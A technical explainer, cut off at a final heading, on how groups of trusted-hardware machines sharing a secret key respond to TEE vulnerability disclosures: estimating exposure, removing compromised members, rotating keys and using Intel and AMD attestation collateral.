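# Removing compromised machines and replacing shared secrets after trusted-hardware vulnerabilities

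## Trusted hardware, attestation and the secrets a group shares

Some distributed systems give every machine in a group the same secret key, and let a machine in only after its processor has proved which program it runs. Suppose three hospitals keep a joint database of patient records. The hospitals run one machine each, A, B and C, and every machine stores a full copy of the database, encrypted under the shared key. The hospitals want joint statistics, but none wants another's administrators reading its patients' files. Each machine must therefore keep the key where its own administrator cannot reach it.

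That place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and operating system. If someone discloses a flaw in it, the hospitals have to work out what has leaked, remove the affected machines, replace the key, and deal with the records that the old key can still decrypt. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps the data of its smart contracts encrypted, has dealt with such a flaw. Two other projects have designed procedures for parts of this response: Oasis, a blockchain platform with a committee of key-holding machines, and the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source software for services that several organisations govern together.

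### What the hardware protects, and from whom

The common definition of a TEE comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms. A TEE gives some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter its code. These parties include other programs on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, the cloud provider and anyone with physical access to the hardware.

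Intel SGX, the oldest of the systems relevant here, protects a program and its memory, which together form an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Each system has a trusted computing base (TCB), the components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For SGX, *SoK* by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues lists the processor, its microcode, a few enclaves that Intel supplies and signs, and part of Intel's development kit.

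So hospital C's administrator can have full control of C's operating system and still not see the key. But the administrator can switch C off, wipe its disk, or replace the disk's contents with last month's. TEEs do not defend against denial of service, long and invasive physical attacks such as scraping a chip open, or tampering at the factory. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should resist cheaper physical attacks, such as listening in on the memory bus, and that the overall aim is to make attacks too costly to be worth mounting. It also concedes that the whole assurance depends on there being no exploitable side channel, meaning no way to infer secrets from signals such as power use and timing.

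*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that a machine's TEE can be trusted once its attestation has been verified, although it treats the hosts, operators and users as untrusted. A processor flaw makes that assumption false even though the rest of CCF still works as designed.

### How a machine joins

Suppose A and B are already running and C is about to join. The program inside C's TEE first generates a key pair, and the private key never leaves the TEE.

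C's processor then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code runs in the TEE and at which security version. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, by Anati, Gueron and colleagues, describes Intel's original design. The code's identity is its measurement, a SHA-256 hash of a log that records the contents, position and security flags of every memory page in the enclave. Any change to the program changes the hash. The security version is a number that developers raise when a release fixes a security problem, so two releases with different features can have the same security version. The hardware and firmware have their own security level, and Intel ties the key that signs attestations to it. The attestation also includes a 256-bit field that the program can fill with any data, and C's program fills it with a hash of its new public key.

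Because the signed statement includes the hash of the public key, only the enclave that made the key pair can decrypt the group's secret when it is sent back. Without the hash, C's administrator could attach a public key made on a laptop to a genuine statement from C's enclave and read the secret.

On SGX, an Intel-supplied program called the Quoting Enclave signs the statement with the machine's attestation key. In the current version of the scheme, according to Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the Quoting Enclave generates this key itself, and a chain of certificates links it back to Intel. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign statements about enclaves that do not exist. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that uses a leaked key to run SGX programs on ordinary AMD, ARM or Apple processors, where the operator can observe them.

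A now verifies the signature on C's statement and checks that the measurement is in the group's list of approved programs and that the security version is no lower than the group's minimum. A also checks that the statement was made in response to a challenge it has just sent, since otherwise C could replay an old statement. Microsoft's *Establish trust on Azure confidential ledger* describes a commercial service that works this way. The statement contains the measurement and a hash of the node's public key, and the service admits the node only if the measurement is among the values allowed in its governance records.

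If everything passes, A encrypts the group secret to C's public key. The group secret is the key or seed that every admitted member holds and uses to derive the keys for shared data. Secret Network's *Full Node Boostrap* describes a process that closely follows this pattern. The new node posts its attestation, its public key and a random number to the blockchain. The existing nodes' enclaves verify the attestation, derive an encryption key from the network's private exchange key and the new node's public key, and encrypt the network's seed with it. The new node derives the same encryption key from its own private key and the network's public exchange key, then decrypts the seed.

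In CCF, a node whose attestation passes remains "pending" until the members of the consortium vote to trust it. Microsoft's *Running a CCF Service* explains that an existing node sends the new node the service's private key and the secrets that decrypt the ledger (the framework's record of all transactions) only after that vote. Secret Network's registration procedure has no comparable vote, so admission there depends on attestation alone.

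The last step is sealing, which encrypts data for local storage under a key that only an approved enclave on the same processor can derive. C seals the group secret to its disk so that the secret survives a reboot. On SGX, the developer chooses which enclaves are approved. Sealing to the measurement lets only the identical program read the data, so an updated version can't. Sealing to the signer lets any enclave signed by the same developer read the data, provided its security version is at least the one the sealing program chose. Secret Network's nodes seal to the signer, which makes upgrades easy but also means that whoever holds the developer's signing key can authorise a new program that opens the sealed copy.

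On AMD SEV-SNP, the sealing key depends on the chip's identity and the virtual machine's measurement at launch, according to Internet Computer's *Trusted Execution Environments*. Intel TDX 1.5 has no sealing, but Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* describes a workaround that uses an SGX enclave on the same host.

An attestation establishes only that a machine was in a good state when its processor signed, and Anati and colleagues expected many services to ask for one rarely, for instance at enrolment. Sealing affects removal because it lets a machine recover a secret after a restart without being given it again. A Secret Network node, for example, reads the seed from its own disk and carries on. CCF does not let a crashed node resume from storage, because a malicious host could restore an outdated disk. The node has to join again under a new identity.

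When someone finds a repairable flaw in the TCB, the vendor issues a fix and later marks machines without it as out of date in attestation results. This process is called TCB recovery. Intel says its purpose is to let parties that rely on SGX check whether a machine has the update.

### Why every member holds the same secret

Designers usually have a group's machines share a secret so that one can stand in for another, although a hospital could in principle keep its own key and answer requests only for its own records. In CCF, any node can answer a read request, so a user whose node fails tries the next one. A group of *n* nodes survives the crash of ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ of them, so the hospitals can keep running after losing one of three machines. If more fail, the service can restart from a single surviving copy of the ledger, provided the members help recover the key, though the latest transactions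 may be missing. Secret Network gives a further reason for each validator's TEE to store the seed, which is that every validator processes every transaction.

Although the hospitals can survive one crash, a single leak would break confidentiality for all of them, because C's copy of the key opens everything that A and B store. According to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*, anyone who obtained the network's original seed would hold the master key to the entire network's state. Van Schaik and colleagues registered a single server without the funds needed to validate transactions, and it received the seed like any other node. They extracted the seed and could then decrypt the internal state of every contract on the network.

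Adding machines increases the risk that a group's shared secrets leak. If each machine had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, a group of three would have about a 3% chance of a leak that year, and a group of a hundred would have about a 63% chance. In practice, one hardware flaw affects every machine with the same processor design, so the chances are not independent. The group's exposure therefore depends heavily on the weakest hardware that its admission rules still accept.

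### Three keys and one theft

Suppose the hospitals change their key every month. They use K1 in January, K2 in February and K3 in March, and in mid-February a thief breaks into C's enclave and copies K2. The thief can then read everything encrypted in February. Whether the data from January and March is also exposed depends on two separate properties.

| Month | Key | Can the thief read that month's records? | Property that prevents it |
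|---|---|---|---|
| January | K1 | Only if K1 can be had from K2 or from what C still stores | Forward secrecy |
| February | K2 | Yes | None |
| March | K3 | Only if K3 can be had from K2, or if the thief can still get K3 from a member | Post-compromise security |

Forward secrecy means that stealing today's key does not reveal data protected by earlier keys. Post-compromise security means that once a stolen key has been successfully replaced, it does not reveal later data. *RFC 9750* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues) lists them as separate goals for Messaging Layer Security, a protocol for encrypted group chat.

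A group can easily have one without the other. Suppose each new key is a hash of the last, so K2 = H(K1) and K3 = H(K2), and every machine deletes the old key after each step. A thief who steals K2 in February cannot reverse the hash to recover K1, so January is safe. *Analysis and Improvements of the Sender Keys Protocol for Group Messaging* (2023) notes that this is a standard, efficient way to get forward secrecy. But the thief can hash K2 to get K3 while it is still February. If the hospitals instead draw K3 at random, K2 is useless for computing it. But if every machine keeps K1 and K2 to read old records, a theft in March exposes all three months.

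Fresh randomness is also not sufficient for post-compromise security. If C is still a member on 1 March, A will encrypt K3 to C, and whoever controls C's enclave will have it. The same happens if the thief also took C's attestation key and uses it to enrol a machine that exists only in software. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) accounts for this by including an explicit healing event in its formal definition. If the session heals at time *h* and the attacker knows a key used to send a later message, there must have been another compromise after *h*. What counts as healing varies by protocol, but for the hospitals it must include removing C, or at least repairing it.

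Forward secrecy does not protect old data that a compromised machine can still read. *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), an interview study of protesters in Hong Kong, found that people wanted old messages to be safe if the police seized a phone. A forward-secret protocol would not have ensured that, because the messages remained on the device. Databases have the same problem. If doctors still need January's records in March, some machine must hold K1 or a readable copy.

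Projects use the names of these properties inconsistently, which makes their security claims easy to misread. Oasis' *ADR 0021* (2022), a design document for short-lived secrets, uses "forward-secret" in the ordinary sense: breaking an enclave does not expose the secrets of earlier periods, which the enclaves never seal to disk. Oasis' *ADR 0022* (2023) proposes "forward-secret master secrets", but there the term means that a compromised enclave cannot reveal secrets generated after its upgrade or obsolescence, which is post-compromise security. In the same design, every enclave copies all the earlier master secrets when it starts, so breaking one exposes them all. Other projects speak of "backward secrecy", which *Bridging Theory and Practice* treats as a synonym for post-compromise security, and Phala, which also builds on TEEs, advertises key rotation as giving "forward and backward data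 secrecy". Cryptographers have complained about the inconsistency too, and a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Naming and classifying a security property* could find no consistent definition of "forward secrecy". It is safer to ignore the label and ask whether a thief who holds the current key can get the earlier ones, the later ones, or both.

### Data keys and wrapping keys

Most systems use two keys to reduce the work of changing a large database's key every month. Say the hospitals' database is 10 terabytes. The hospitals encrypt it once under a 32-byte data key, then encrypt the data key under a second key, the wrapping key, and store the small result next to the database. A machine that needs a record uses the wrapping key to decrypt the data key, and the data key to decrypt the record. GitLab stores its users' secrets this way, with the encrypted data key beside the encrypted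 secret.

Replacing the wrapping key now means rewriting a few dozen bytes (re-wrapping), while replacing the data key for existing records means reading and writing all 10 terabytes (re-encryption). The computer maker Oxide gives this as a design reason in its notes on disk encryption, since each disk holds a lot of data that its engineers do not want to re-encrypt when keys change.

CCF has both kinds of key. Its ledger secret is a data key that all trusted nodes share and use to encrypt the private part of every transaction. A separate wrapping key encrypts the ledger secret for emergency recovery. According to Microsoft, the framework splits this wrapping key into shares, one for each consortium member with a recovery role. With a threshold of two, any two hospitals could together recover the ledger after a total failure, but one hospital's share alone would reveal nothing.

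How much work follows depends on which of the two keys the thief took from C. Re-wrapping the data key may be enough if the thief took only the wrapping key and never gets a copy of the small encrypted file that contains the data key, including an old copy from a backup. But C had to decrypt the data key to serve records, so that key was in C's enclave too. A thief who has the data key can decrypt a copy of the encrypted database, such as the one on C's disk.

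## Working out what a disclosure has exposed

The hospitals could choose between re-wrapping and re-encryption because they knew which key the thief had taken from C. After a real disclosure, a group rarely knows which keys were stolen, or even whether any were. Researchers publish what an attack can extract from a given processor, and the group has to decide which of its own secrets to treat as stolen, and from what date.

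The right response depends on whether the attack lets someone read what a member holds, extract an attestation key, or change what a member's code does. Many attacks allow several of these, and the group then needs every response that applies. The response also depends on whether the vendor offers a fix, which it often doesn't for attacks that need physical access.

### Reading a member's memory or sealed files

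If an attacker can read the memory of C's TEE, the hospitals should treat every secret in it as stolen. These secrets are the group secret, the data keys C had unwrapped and C's own private key. In CCF, they also include the service's private key, which would let the attacker impersonate the whole service. The hospitals must repair or remove C and then replace all of these secrets, because a patch prevents further theft but leaves the attacker with whatever was already stolen.

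Sealed files are also at risk, because an attack that reads memory can obtain the sealing key while an enclave is using it. In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin extracted the sealing key of Intel's Quoting Enclave on a machine that had all of Intel's updates at the time. They used the key to open the enclave's sealed file, which contained the machine's attestation key. They could also alter a sealed file and reseal it without the enclave being able to detect the change.

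Other attacks leak much less. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues lists many that reveal only which parts of memory a program accesses, in blocks of 64 bytes for attacks on the cache and 4 kilobytes for attacks using page faults. Developers can defend against these with constant-time code, whose memory accesses do not depend on the secret. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends the same defense against an attack that infers data from the access patterns of TDX virtual machines. For attacks like these, the group should check whether the code that handles its secret is constant-time. If it is, there is little reason to replace the secret. If it isn't, it is safer to treat the secret as stolen.

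### Forging a member

A fake member enrolled with a stolen attestation key would receive any replacement secret too. The group therefore has to stop admitting machines, look for members that nobody can vouch for, remove them, and only then replace the secret.

How long a stolen attestation key stays useful depends on the group's minimum security version. Years after Foreshadow appeared in 2018, van Schaik and colleagues could still use it to extract keys from unpatched machines. Intel and AMD both tie attestation keys to the platform's security version, so a verifier that rejects unpatched machines also rejects keys stolen from them.

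Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke that protection on AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's attestation keys from a root seed, using a method that prevents a key stolen under old firmware from signing reports for newer firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using software alone, and could then sign reports for any firmware version. Requiring a minimum version therefore gives no protection against a chip whose seed has leaked. The group has to exclude the chip by its identity or stop admitting chips of that generation based on attestation alone.

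A verifier also cannot always tell which processor signed an attestation. Intel's older attestation scheme, EPID, has an anonymous mode that hides the signer's identity. According to the *SGAxe* paper, one stolen key could in that mode produce signatures for a group of millions of processors. Intel did not recommend the mode by default.

An attacker can also obtain a false attestation without stealing a key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine on an Intel TDX server and overwrote the machine's recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The server then signed a valid report with false contents. Blocking the server stops this kind of forgery because it depends on that server, whereas an attacker with an extracted key can continue forging reports even after the server is scrapped.

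Groups that use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have to watch for CPU flaws too. A GPU's attestation covers only the GPU, so the verifier also needs the CPU's attestation to know that the virtual machine controlling the GPU is protected. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers, researchers used stolen CPU attestation keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without a TEE. DDRop also forges TDX attestations, so it should threaten NVIDIA's protection in the same way.

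### When a member's code or data can be altered

An attacker who can alter a member's code can make it release the secret and produce false results. If this happened to C, the other hospitals would have to doubt the statistics it computed, any attestations it checked for newcomers, and any keys it generated, since altered code could pick a key the attacker already knows. They would need to stop accepting C's output, recompute its past results on a sound machine, and generate the new secret somewhere else.

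AMD has fixed several flaws of this kind. Shen and Qin recount that one, CVE-2024-56161, let attackers load their own microcode. AMD lists processors from the EPYC 7001 to the 9005 series as affected by it. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, describes another flaw that let an administrator write to the table that controls access to guest memory. For many such flaws, AMD publishes the minimum version that a verifier should require in an attestation.

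Some integrity failures leak nothing. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor can make a guest lose its most recent updates on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC servers. After such an attack, the hospitals would need to check their records for missing entries, but would have much less reason to replace the key.

A vendor's classification of a vulnerability is a poor guide to what has been exposed. AMD's advisory for the Fabricked attack, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), describes a threat to integrity, and its severity score lists no impact on confidentiality. But Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers gained full read and write access to protected memory and forged attestations, without physical access. A group that read only the score might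 patch its machines but keep its shared secret, which it should also replace.

### Physical attacks that the vendor will not patch

WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all need someone to attach a cheap device to the server. KU Leuven, the university that developed Battering RAM, says its device costs under 50 euros. The parts for DDRop cost $159, and the attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device.

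Intel says WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the protection boundary of the memory encryption in these servers. That encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed memory. Intel says it stated this in 2021, and it does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It takes the same position on newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies gave the same response to DDRop.

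Intel's security boundary covers fewer attacks than the Confidential Computing Consortium's account of TEEs, under which they should resist even low-cost attacks such as listening in on the memory bus. A group that relied on the consortium's account needs other protection against those attacks, and attestation will not reveal that it is missing. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The group has no safe version to require, and a replacement secret stays safe only until someone with an interception device next gets physical access to the machine.

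The remaining step is to control who can touch the machines. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the advice after WireTap was to run servers in secure physical environments and use cloud providers with independent physical security. A locked server room isn't enough for the hospitals, because C's administrator has the key and is the person A and B want to keep out. C would have to move its machines to a data centre that its own staff cannot enter. A and B would then depend on the data centre's staff, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could reach a server.

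Some hardware may be somewhat less exposed. Intel says a cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. On TDX, this mode stops DDRop from exposing another customer's virtual machine, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. Oasis says WireTap and Battering RAM did not affect its key managers because they run on the older SGX v1, which encrypts memory differently.

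Vendors sometimes fix vulnerabilities they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns an attack that could let someone run code on the AMD security processor. AMD places the attack outside its threat model because it needs physical access, but has released fixed firmware. A group should therefore read the list of fixes as well as the statement of scope.

### The main disclosures and the hardware they affect

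Whether a group has to act depends on which hardware is affected. In April 2026, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher's claim to have extracted a key that unlocks the device-specific SGX keys on its Gemini Lake processors. These are Pentium Silver and Celeron chips, and Intel says TDX is not affected. If a group's rules would admit any SGX processor with a valid attestation, the group needs to check for Gemini Lake machines even if it believes it has only Xeon servers, because one could have joined.

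Lists of affected hardware also grow after a disclosure. Intel describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms when used against SGX. Within weeks, TEE.fail extended WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, so a group that had responded to WireTap by buying newer Xeons would have been exposed again. For Fabricked, AMD's description mentions "some Zen 5-based products", while its table of fixes goes back two generations to the EPYC 7003. The table covers more hardware, so it is safer to go by that.

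Some of the flaws from 2026 have no published attack. In August, Intel (2026) released firmware for flaws in the TDX module that may allow information disclosure or escalation of privilege, and Intel (2026) released microcode for a separate TDX flaw on some Xeon 6 processors. Intel rated both advisories high severity. When an advisory lists only "information disclosure", it is safest to assume that the attacker can read a member's memory.

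| Disclosure | Affected hardware | What an attacker can get | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (August 2018) | Intel processors with SGX | Enclave memory, attestation keys | Yes | van Schaik and colleagues |
| SGAxe (first results January 2020) | SGX processors with transactional memory | Enclave memory, sealing keys, attestation keys | Microcode, scheduled for June 2020 | van Schaik and colleagues |
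| ÆPIC Leak (August 2022) | SGX desktops and servers, including Rocket Lake | Enclave secrets, attestation keys | TCB recovery set for November 2022, for some machines January 2023 | van Schaik and colleagues |
| CVE-2024-56161 (2025) | AMD EPYC 7001 to 9005 | Control of microcode | Yes, from December 2024 | AMD |
| WireTap and Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Third-generation Xeon; Battering RAM also AMD SEV-SNP | SGX attestation keys; with Battering RAM, reading and writing of protected memory | None planned | Intel |
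| AMD-SB-3020 (October 2025) | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Loss of guest memory integrity | Firmware | Thomas-Krenn |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys; NVIDIA GPU attestation undermined | None planned | Intel, AMD |
| TDXRay (April 2026) | Intel TDX | Data inferred from access patterns | Constant-time code | Intel |
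| SGX key claim (March–April 2026) | Intel Gemini Lake | Key that unlocks device-specific SGX keys | Earlier mitigations; attestation service update | Intel |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Guest memory, forged attestations | Yes, from November 2025 | AMD |
| Root seed extraction (May 2026) | EPYC 7003 | Attestation keys for every firmware version | Proposed remedies change the chip's design | Shen and Qin |
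| Security processor code execution (August 2026) | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Possible code execution on the security processor | Yes, from November 2025 | AMD |
| TDX advisories (August 2026) | TDX modules; some Xeon 6 | Information disclosure, escalation of privilege | Firmware and microcode | Intel, Intel |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | On TDX, guest memory and forged attestations; less on SEV-SNP | No simple software patch | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

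### Since when

A flaw exists from the day the processor ships, and some people know of it before the public does. The SGAxe researchers told Intel in October 2019, published first results in January 2020 and expected a fix in June. The Fabricked researchers told AMD in August 2025, eight months before publication. Shen and Qin's attack starts from a flaw that AMD announced in 2021 without technical details, and they were the first to show that it was exploitable. Another attacker could have found any of these flaws earlier and kept quiet.

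It is safer to count possible exposure from the day the first vulnerable machine received the secret than from the date of disclosure. Nobody could have stolen the secret from such a machine before that day. The list of machines must include those that have since left the group, because they held the secret too.

If the flaw lets an attacker extract attestation keys, the exposure may extend beyond the group's known machines. The attacker could have taken a key from any processor of the affected type and used it to enrol a fake member. The group then has to search its admission records back to the first day when the affected hardware existed and the group's rules accepted it. A fake member received the secret on the day it was admitted.

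A machine offers little evidence that a group could use to show that nothing happened and so shorten the window. The attack in the *SGAxe* paper worked while the enclave was idle. DDRop can leave the victim running as before, with its attestation unchanged. Physical attacks are somewhat easier to rule out because a data centre may have records of who opened which rack, but those records would not show a device that someone installed before delivery.

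When there is no evidence of whether a secret was stolen, the decision to act depends on how much work the response would take. After WireTap, Secret Network replaced its seed although it had no sign that anyone had stolen it. Suspicion is usually enough to justify replacing a short secret, but it may not be enough to justify re-encrypting years of records.

### Old sealed files

An attacker can use a sealed file to steal a secret long after the enclave has deleted it. Suppose the administrator of machine C copies a sealed file today, when nobody knows how to open it. C then leaves the group with no known compromise. Two years later, someone publishes an attack that extracts sealing keys from C's processor, and the administrator uses it to open the old copy.

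According to the *SGAxe* paper, the sealing key on SGX also depends on the processor's security version, so an update that raises the version gives new files a new key. The group should assume that a patched processor can still derive the older keys, since otherwise a node could lose access to its own sealed data at every such update. According to Shen and Qin, AMD similarly designed its attestation keys so that the seed for a newer firmware version can be used to compute the seeds for older ones.

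Patching does not make an old sealed file safe. If the patched processor can still derive the old sealing key, a future flaw in the patched version could expose the file. If it can't, C's administrator can leave the machine unpatched and use the existing flaw. The file stays secret only if nobody extracts the sealing key while the processor still exists, and A and B cannot enforce that on a machine they do not control. A system avoids this problem if its nodes never seal the secret and instead rejoin the group after each restart.

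### A worked example

Suppose the hospitals generate a new random key each quarter. When a quarter ends, every machine deletes the old key, but A keeps a copy offline for the archive. C joins on 20 May 2025 and receives the second-quarter key. On 12 January 2026, researchers publish an attack that reads enclave memory on C's processor. C installs the vendor's fix on 2 February, and the hospitals switch to a new key on 9 February.

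| | Narrow window | Cautious window |
|---|---|---|
| When a theft could have happened | 12 January to 2 February 2026 (21 days) | 20 May 2025 to 2 February 2026 (258 days) |
| Keys to treat as stolen | First quarter of 2026 | Second, third and fourth quarters of 2025, and first quarter of 2026 |
| Records to treat as readable | 1 January to 9 February 2026 | 1 April 2025 to 9 February 2026 |

The exposed records cover a different period from the one in which the key could have been stolen, because the second-quarter key also opens the records from the seven weeks before C joined. On 2 February the fix stops attackers from reading C's memory, but a thief who already has the key can read new records until the hospitals stop using it a week later.

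Under the narrow window, the hospitals replace one key and deal with less than six weeks of records. Under the cautious window, they must also handle three quarters of archived records and check every place that might hold a copy, including C's old backups. They may have to tell many more patients.

The narrow window assumes that nobody used the attack before it was published and that C's earlier keys were gone by January. If C had sealed each quarter's key to its disk and the administrator had kept the files, someone who stole the sealing key in January 2026 could open all four. A and B cannot inspect every copy of C's disk, so they should use the cautious window if C sealed its keys.

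## Removing affected machines and keeping them out

Whichever window the hospitals choose, they must repair or remove C before they replace the key, because otherwise A would encrypt the new key to C as well. The processor's vendor marks unpatched machines as out of date in attestation results, but after some disclosures this has taken months. The hospitals can remove C on the first day if their system lets them remove members themselves.

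### How a vendor marks a machine as out of date

Recovery begins when Intel issues a fix, and some fixes are harder to install than others. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, an operator can load some SGX microcode fixes without restarting the server, but has to shut down every enclave, raise the recorded security version and start the enclaves again. A fix to the TDX module can also load while the server runs if the hypervisor supports this, and otherwise needs a restart. Other fixes count in attestation only after the operator installs a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, from the manufacturer. A CCF node that restarts must rejoin under a new identity, so the group has to readmit every node whose fix needs a restart.

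Intel then publishes a new TCB level, which lists the security version of each TCB component. The list comes in a signed file called the TCB info. A verifier, here hospital A, needs this file, the certificate for C's platform, the lists of revoked certificates and the identity of Intel's Quoting Enclave. Intel calls these files verification collateral.

Next, A compares C's versions with the list. Suppose the new level requires version 9 of the microcode and version 5 of the TDX module, and C has versions 9 and 4. C doesn't meet the new level, because every component must have at least the required version. A then finds the newest level that C does meet and gives C the status Intel assigned to that level, most likely "OutOfDate".

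Some results fall between "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate". Intel uses "ConfigurationNeeded" for a patched machine whose hardware settings leave it exposed, and "SWHardeningNeeded" when the program in the TEE needs its own defences. For ÆPIC Leak, Intel returns "SWHardeningNeeded" even for a patched machine, and adds the configuration warning if hyper-threading (running two threads on one core) is on. A group that accepts only "UpToDate" would therefore reject machines that have every available fix. Intel's collateral doesn't show whether a program has the defences it needs, so the group has to review the program's code before approving its measurement.

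Finally, the group applies its own policy to the result. Intel gives sample policies that set a minimum date for the machine's TCB level, refuse machines affected by particular security advisories, or allow a grace period. The sample grace period is seven months from the date of the machine's own level. Suppose C's level dates from 12 August 2025 and Intel publishes a new one on 10 February 2026, making C out of date. The policy still accepts C until 12 March. If C's level had dated from June 2025, its grace period would have ended in January, before the new level was published. A group that wants to give its members a fixed time after each disclosure needs a different rule.

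Until Intel fixed the problem in late 2025, its verification library could leave advisories about the TDX module out of the advisory lists for several recoveries. The status was correct throughout, so a group should check the status first and use advisories only to make the policy stricter.

Each AMD chip has a different attestation key for each firmware version, and AMD issues a certificate that names both the chip and the version. The verifier compares that version with a minimum that the group has set. According to Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, fetching these certificates when a CCF node starts can take tens of seconds. NVIDIA signs reference values for its GPU firmware. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with these values and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates.

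### Early and standard collateral

A verifier gets each new Intel TCB level around the day of disclosure if it requests "early" collateral, or 12 months later if it requests "standard". In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel told customers that a verifier gets "standard" if it specifies neither.

This default matters a great deal for a group that shares a secret. Intel published the TDX fixes of its twenty-first recovery on 10 February 2026, but they do not reach standard collateral until 10 February 2027. In October 2026, eight months after Intel disclosed the flaws, a verifier with the default setting still uses the level from August 2025 and treats a TDX server without the February fixes as up to date.

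The gap between different valid versions of the TCB info was once at most six weeks, according to Beekman (2025) in *Act now*. Intel extended it to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing products, but Intel's own dates agree with the 12-month figure.

The longer gap also let cloud providers put off updates for a year. Intel signs both the old and the new TCB info, and both are valid, so a provider could hand over the old file and a verifier that checked only the signature could not tell the two apart. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation data numbers, which go up by one with each recovery. A verifier can now reject a TCB info file if its number is too low.

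A group can also use the numbers to choose a level between the two defaults. If a second recovery happens within 12 months of the first, "early" collateral requires both sets of fixes and "standard" requires neither. The group can instead request collateral with the first recovery's number, which enforces the first set of fixes while members install the second.

For a shared secret, "early" with a minimum number is the better setting, since one unpatched member can expose everybody's data. But this setting sometimes rejects good machines. In May 2025 Intel published collateral that required a BIOS update on some servers when a microcode fix loaded at runtime should have been enough. Scott_R_Intel announced a correction for 8 August, nearly three months later, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, and told operators to get new platform certificates and refresh their caches. A group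 should ask a member what it has installed before removing it over a bad result.

Early collateral also eventually excludes old processors. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, it no longer checks it for vulnerabilities, and from the next recovery on, Intel returns no positive result for it under the newest collateral. The hospitals should look up when servicing ends before they buy servers, or a routine recovery could exclude one of their members.

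### How long fixes take to arrive

Even when Intel has a fix ready, many operators cannot install it until their motherboard's maker releases a new BIOS. Van Schaik and colleagues measured this delay for ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find and searched them for microcode that fixed any of six serious SGX flaws. Of roughly 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 fixed one of these flaws on a particular product for the first time.

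HP fixed its products fastest, a median of 25 days after disclosure, and Lenovo slowest, at 125 days. Across all makers, the median of these medians was 52 days. Some products got fixes before the flaw became public, while others got them many months later.

The real delays were probably longer. The researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix had received it by the end of the survey, and they measured when a fix appeared on a maker's website, not when anyone installed it. But the six flaws date from 2018 to 2020, and operators can now load some fixes without a BIOS update, so a modern data centre may be able to patch faster than these figures suggest.

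Intel can also be slow to mark the unpatched machines. It disclosed ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022 and planned to enforce the fix through attestation by 7 March 2023, 210 days later. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022, 112 days after disclosure, but left some popular servers and desktops until January 2023. In the meantime, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status, so a group could not have excluded them with a stricter policy on statuses. It would have had to exclude the affected processors by type.

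Sahira_Intel, in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, announced another postponement in 2022. Enforcement of an earlier set of fixes moved from 19 July 2022 to a target of no later than 18 April 2023, because of feedback from partners and faults that the updates caused on some products. The fixes still protected anyone who installed them.

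Intel defends grace periods by arguing that sudden enforcement could deny service to a large share of a product's users. Each group can now choose early collateral, and a group that does should not have to wait seven months again. But it will have to deal with members whose manufacturers have not released the fix.

### A vendor that kept accepting out-of-date machines

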